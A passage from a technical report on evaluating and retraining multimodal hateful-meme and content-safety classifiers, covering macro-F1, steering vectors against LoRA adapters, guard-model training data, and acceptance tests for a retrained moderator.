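macro-F1 = (F1 on hateful memes + F1 on harmless memes) / 2

Macro-F1 is given here on a scale of 0 to 100. A model that called every FBHM meme hateful would have an F1 of 80 on the hateful memes and 0 on the harmless ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, would be 40. Its accuracy would be 67%, which looks much better. Tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 49.

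The table shows macro-F1 for Qwen3-VL 8B before and after ordinary training on two standard datasets, Hateful Memes and MAMI, a collection of misogynistic memes.

| Version | FBHM | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|--|--|--|--|
| Not trained on memes | 46.0 | 68.3 | 78.6 |
| Trained on Hateful Memes | 45.5 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Trained on MAMI | 46.8 | 70.2 | 80.2 |

Training improved the model on the dataset the training examples came from but not on FBHM, where all three versions scored about the same as guessing. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, did little better on FBHM, at 52.4 and 50.2. Another open model, Pixtral, scored between 41 and 43, close to what it would get by calling every meme hateful.

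The results show that what the models learned from the standard datasets didn't carry over. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models had learned shortcuts specific to those datasets, but the model with no training on memes did just as badly, so the results don't show that shortcuts caused the low scores. FBHM is also harder than a random collection of memes would be, because the researchers chose mechanisms that existing models were known to mishandle.

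### Adapters and steering vectors

Bhaskar and colleagues next tried to fix the problem with a small number of examples. They trained on all ten versions of 50 base memes and tested on the other 450 memes. They compared two methods that leave the model's original weights unchanged.

The first is adapter fine-tuning, in a form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model's layers contain large tables of numbers, or matrices, that transform the data passing through them. LoRA adds a correction to a matrix W, made by multiplying two much smaller matrices:

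W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scale, and training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000 at the inner width of 16 used by the researchers. They put adapters on seven matrices in every layer, for about 29 million trainable numbers in all.

The second method uses steering vectors. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the input so far. Steering adds a learned list to it:

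h′ = h + c × a × v

The vector v is the learned list, a is a learned weight for that layer, and c is an overall strength that the operator sets after training. The model receives the same additions for every meme. With one vector per layer, the whole model has only about 131,000 numbers to learn.

The researchers trained the vectors simultaneously to give the correct label and to reproduce the probabilities that the unmodified model gives when its prompt contains 32 labelled memes as examples. The table shows macro-F1 on FBHM, including results for a prompt with 32 examples and no training. Each range covers three starting points: no training on memes, training on Hateful Memes and training on MAMI.

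| Model | Before | Adapter | Examples in the prompt | Steering vectors |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.5 to 46.8 | 46.3 to 46.7 | 48.7 to 49.6 | 72.8 to 75.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41.4 to 42.8 | 41.3 to 41.5 | 43.6 to 48.0 | 58.1 to 71.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.4 to 46.8 | 44.9 to 45.1 | 48.6 to 50.6 | 51.9 to 56.6 |

Steering worked very well on Qwen, and the improvement extended to all ten communities. It helped Pixtral less in two of three cases and InternVL3.5 only modestly. Adapters made almost no difference to any of the three models.

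The adapters most likely failed because the new adapter replaced the earlier training instead of adding to it, and then barely changed the original model. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of examples, but the other test scores fit the first explanation better. After adapter training, the three versions of Qwen scored 68.0, 68.6 and 68.5 on Hateful Memes and between 79.1 and 80.2 on MAMI, nearly the same as the model with no training on memes. The version trained on Hateful Memes had lost its advantage on that test, and its MAMI score had recovered from 74.1 to 79.6. The scores for Pixtral and InternVL3.5 converged in the same way.

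The adapters may have failed because training hardly took effect. Bhaskar and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much the adapter's weights change at each step, to 0.00002. Singh and colleagues used a rate five times as high when they successfully trained their Nemotron moderator with the same kind of adapter, though on far more data. For steering, by contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues tried 21 values of the strength c. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that adapters can't learn from 500 examples.

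A model with 32 examples in its prompt scored only about 49, so the steering vectors can't have reached 73 just by imitating it. Most of the improvement must have come from the correct labels, which the adapters had too.

The 450 test memes were new, but they used the same mechanisms and communities as the training memes, and the same four researchers created them. Steering raised Qwen's score on FBHM by 27 to 29 points. On outside data, it raised the score by only 1.5 to 2.6 points on Hateful Memes and lowered it by 1.2 to 1.9 points on MAMI, where InternVL3.5 lost 6 points in one case. This difference suggests that the vectors mostly encode how FBHM's memes work.

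The small changes may understate how much steering lowers performance, because the researchers used labelled examples from each dataset to choose a separate strength for it. A platform would need one strength for all its posts, so scores for all three datasets at a single strength would be a better measure.

Qwen also continued to flag harmless memes after steering. It flagged fewer because of an unusual font, and the largest group of such errors shrank from 44 memes to 14. But it still often flagged counterspeech, in which hostile words appear next to a group's name. A platform that automatically removed such posts would silence people objecting to hatred.

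Bhaskar and colleagues examined 50 hateful memes that the steered model had caught, hiding one part of each meme at a time. In 84% of cases, hiding any single part left the verdict unchanged. They take this as a sign that the model combines text and picture, but a model that reacted to a meme's general style would also keep its verdict. Replacing the picture or text with a harmless one would be a better test, because the correct answer would change.

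### Large mixtures of real and synthetic data

Companies that build guard models train on far more data, so they can include many kinds of harmless example. *SingGuard* describes a collection of about 600,000 multimodal examples and 2.5 million text ones. For each fine-grained type of harm, one model writes harmful requests and answers, while another writes refusals, safe answers and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. For multimodal data, the developers generate or look up harmful and harmless pictures and texts, then pair them in different combinations. They also split harmful intentions between text and picture, as described in earlier sections.

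Other training examples pair the same post with different policies. A post may be unsafe under one set of rules but safe after the developers add an exception. The model cannot predict the new label from the post's picture or lettering alone, so it has to read the rules.

The developers tested SingGuard on their own benchmark. The table compares SingGuard's 8-billion-parameter version with Qwen3-VL 8B. The false alarm rates can be calculated from the published precision, recall, accuracy and post counts.

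| Part of the benchmark | Recall, Qwen3-VL | Recall, SingGuard | False alarms, Qwen3-VL | False alarms, SingGuard |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Pictures alone | 50.4% | 96.1% | 3.0% | 14.9% |
| Text-image pairs | 97.1% | 99.6% | 52.3% | 0.7% |
| Attacks, including split intentions | 26.9% | 91.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% |

SingGuard catches far more harmful pictures and attacks than Qwen3-VL, but it also wrongly flags about five times as many harmless pictures. It raises almost no false alarms on text-image pairs. The harmless pictures include medical, artistic and educational material, so its 14.9% false alarm rate on them is probably higher than the rate on ordinary posts. The scores above 99% on the pairs may be partly due to similarities between the benchmark and the training data, since the same team built both using related methods.

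SingGuard's improvement on memes was smaller. Its F1 on Hateful Memes was 0.857, compared with 0.806 for Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.878 for GPT-5.1. Hateful Memes probably wasn't an outside test, because SingGuard's training data includes hateful memes and its developers allowed themselves to use the training portions of datasets they later tested on.

Tests with changed rules show a similar trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. On posts that a new rule changed from safe to unsafe, SingGuard's slower reasoning mode was 57% accurate, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL. On posts that were safe under both the old and new rules, it was 91.6% accurate, slightly below Qwen3-VL's 94.4%.

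Singh and colleagues' approach to pictures was the opposite of MMIT's. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes the resulting model as an adapter-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 4B. In the human-labelled part of the training data, 99% of the images are real photographs or text on a plain background. In one procedure, annotators received real pictures and wrote requests to go with them, so the same kind of picture could appear with either label. This makes it harder for a model to use a generated look as a sign of harm.

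Synthetic data fills gaps in the training mixture, such as rare harms, refusals and attempts to get around safety rules. The researchers also added harmless documents, charts and diagrams so that the model would block fewer of them. However, avoiding generated pictures in training can make synthetic images harder to classify. NVIDIA warns that the model's predecessor may have trouble with these images, which are now common on social media.

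Training raised Gemma's F1 from 0.75 to 0.90 on one image-and-text benchmark and from 0.60 to 0.71 on another. The trained model wrongly flagged 3.0% of exam questions with pictures, 6.0% of scanned documents and 0.1% of science diagrams, compared with 6.1%, 1.5% and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Singh and colleagues don't give these rates for Gemma before training, so it is unclear whether the harmless documents helped. They also report no results on memes, and their harmless tests don't contain close counterparts of harmful posts.

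In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu (2026) describe a guard model trained on automatically generated text-image pairs whose parts are harmless separately but unsafe together. They report that it outperformed existing guards on several outside tests and remained useful for harmless requests.

### Deciding whether to accept a retrained model

An operator should run the old and new models on the same posts, with the threshold and other settings fixed in advance for all tests. The operator should also set the limits for passing before seeing the results, because a large gain in recall could otherwise make it easy to excuse a rise in false alarms.

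The tests need enough posts to detect a meaningful change. If the two models disagree on 4% of harmless posts, the tester would need about 1,500 unrelated harmless posts to measure the change in the false alarm rate to within 1 percentage point.

The limits in the table are examples for a platform whose staff review flagged posts. Automatic removal would require stricter limits. MiShield's false alarms rose by 6 points, so it would fail the second test if its harmless sets were used as the counterparts. The operator could raise MiShield's threshold and run all four tests again, preferably on new posts.

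| Test | What it contains | Example of a passing result | What a failure suggests |
|--|--|--|--|
| New fused inputs | Harmful posts with new seed sentences, keywords, templates, pictures and lettering | The EFR falls by at least half, and the top of its 95% interval is below 20% | The model memorised its training posts or their format |
| Harmless counterparts | Posts with the same kinds of picture and lettering, changed just enough to be acceptable | The false alarm rate rises by no more than 2 points | The model reacts to a shortcut, or flags more readily in general |
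| Outside data | Harmful pairs built by another team, and a random sample of the platform's own posts | Recall on the pairs rises at least half as much as on the new fused inputs, and the model flags less than 1% of harmless platform posts | The model learned how one tool or team builds its examples |
| Original test set | The posts used to evaluate the model before retraining | Recall falls by no more than 1 point, and the false alarm rate rises by no more than 1 point | The model lost some of its earlier ability |
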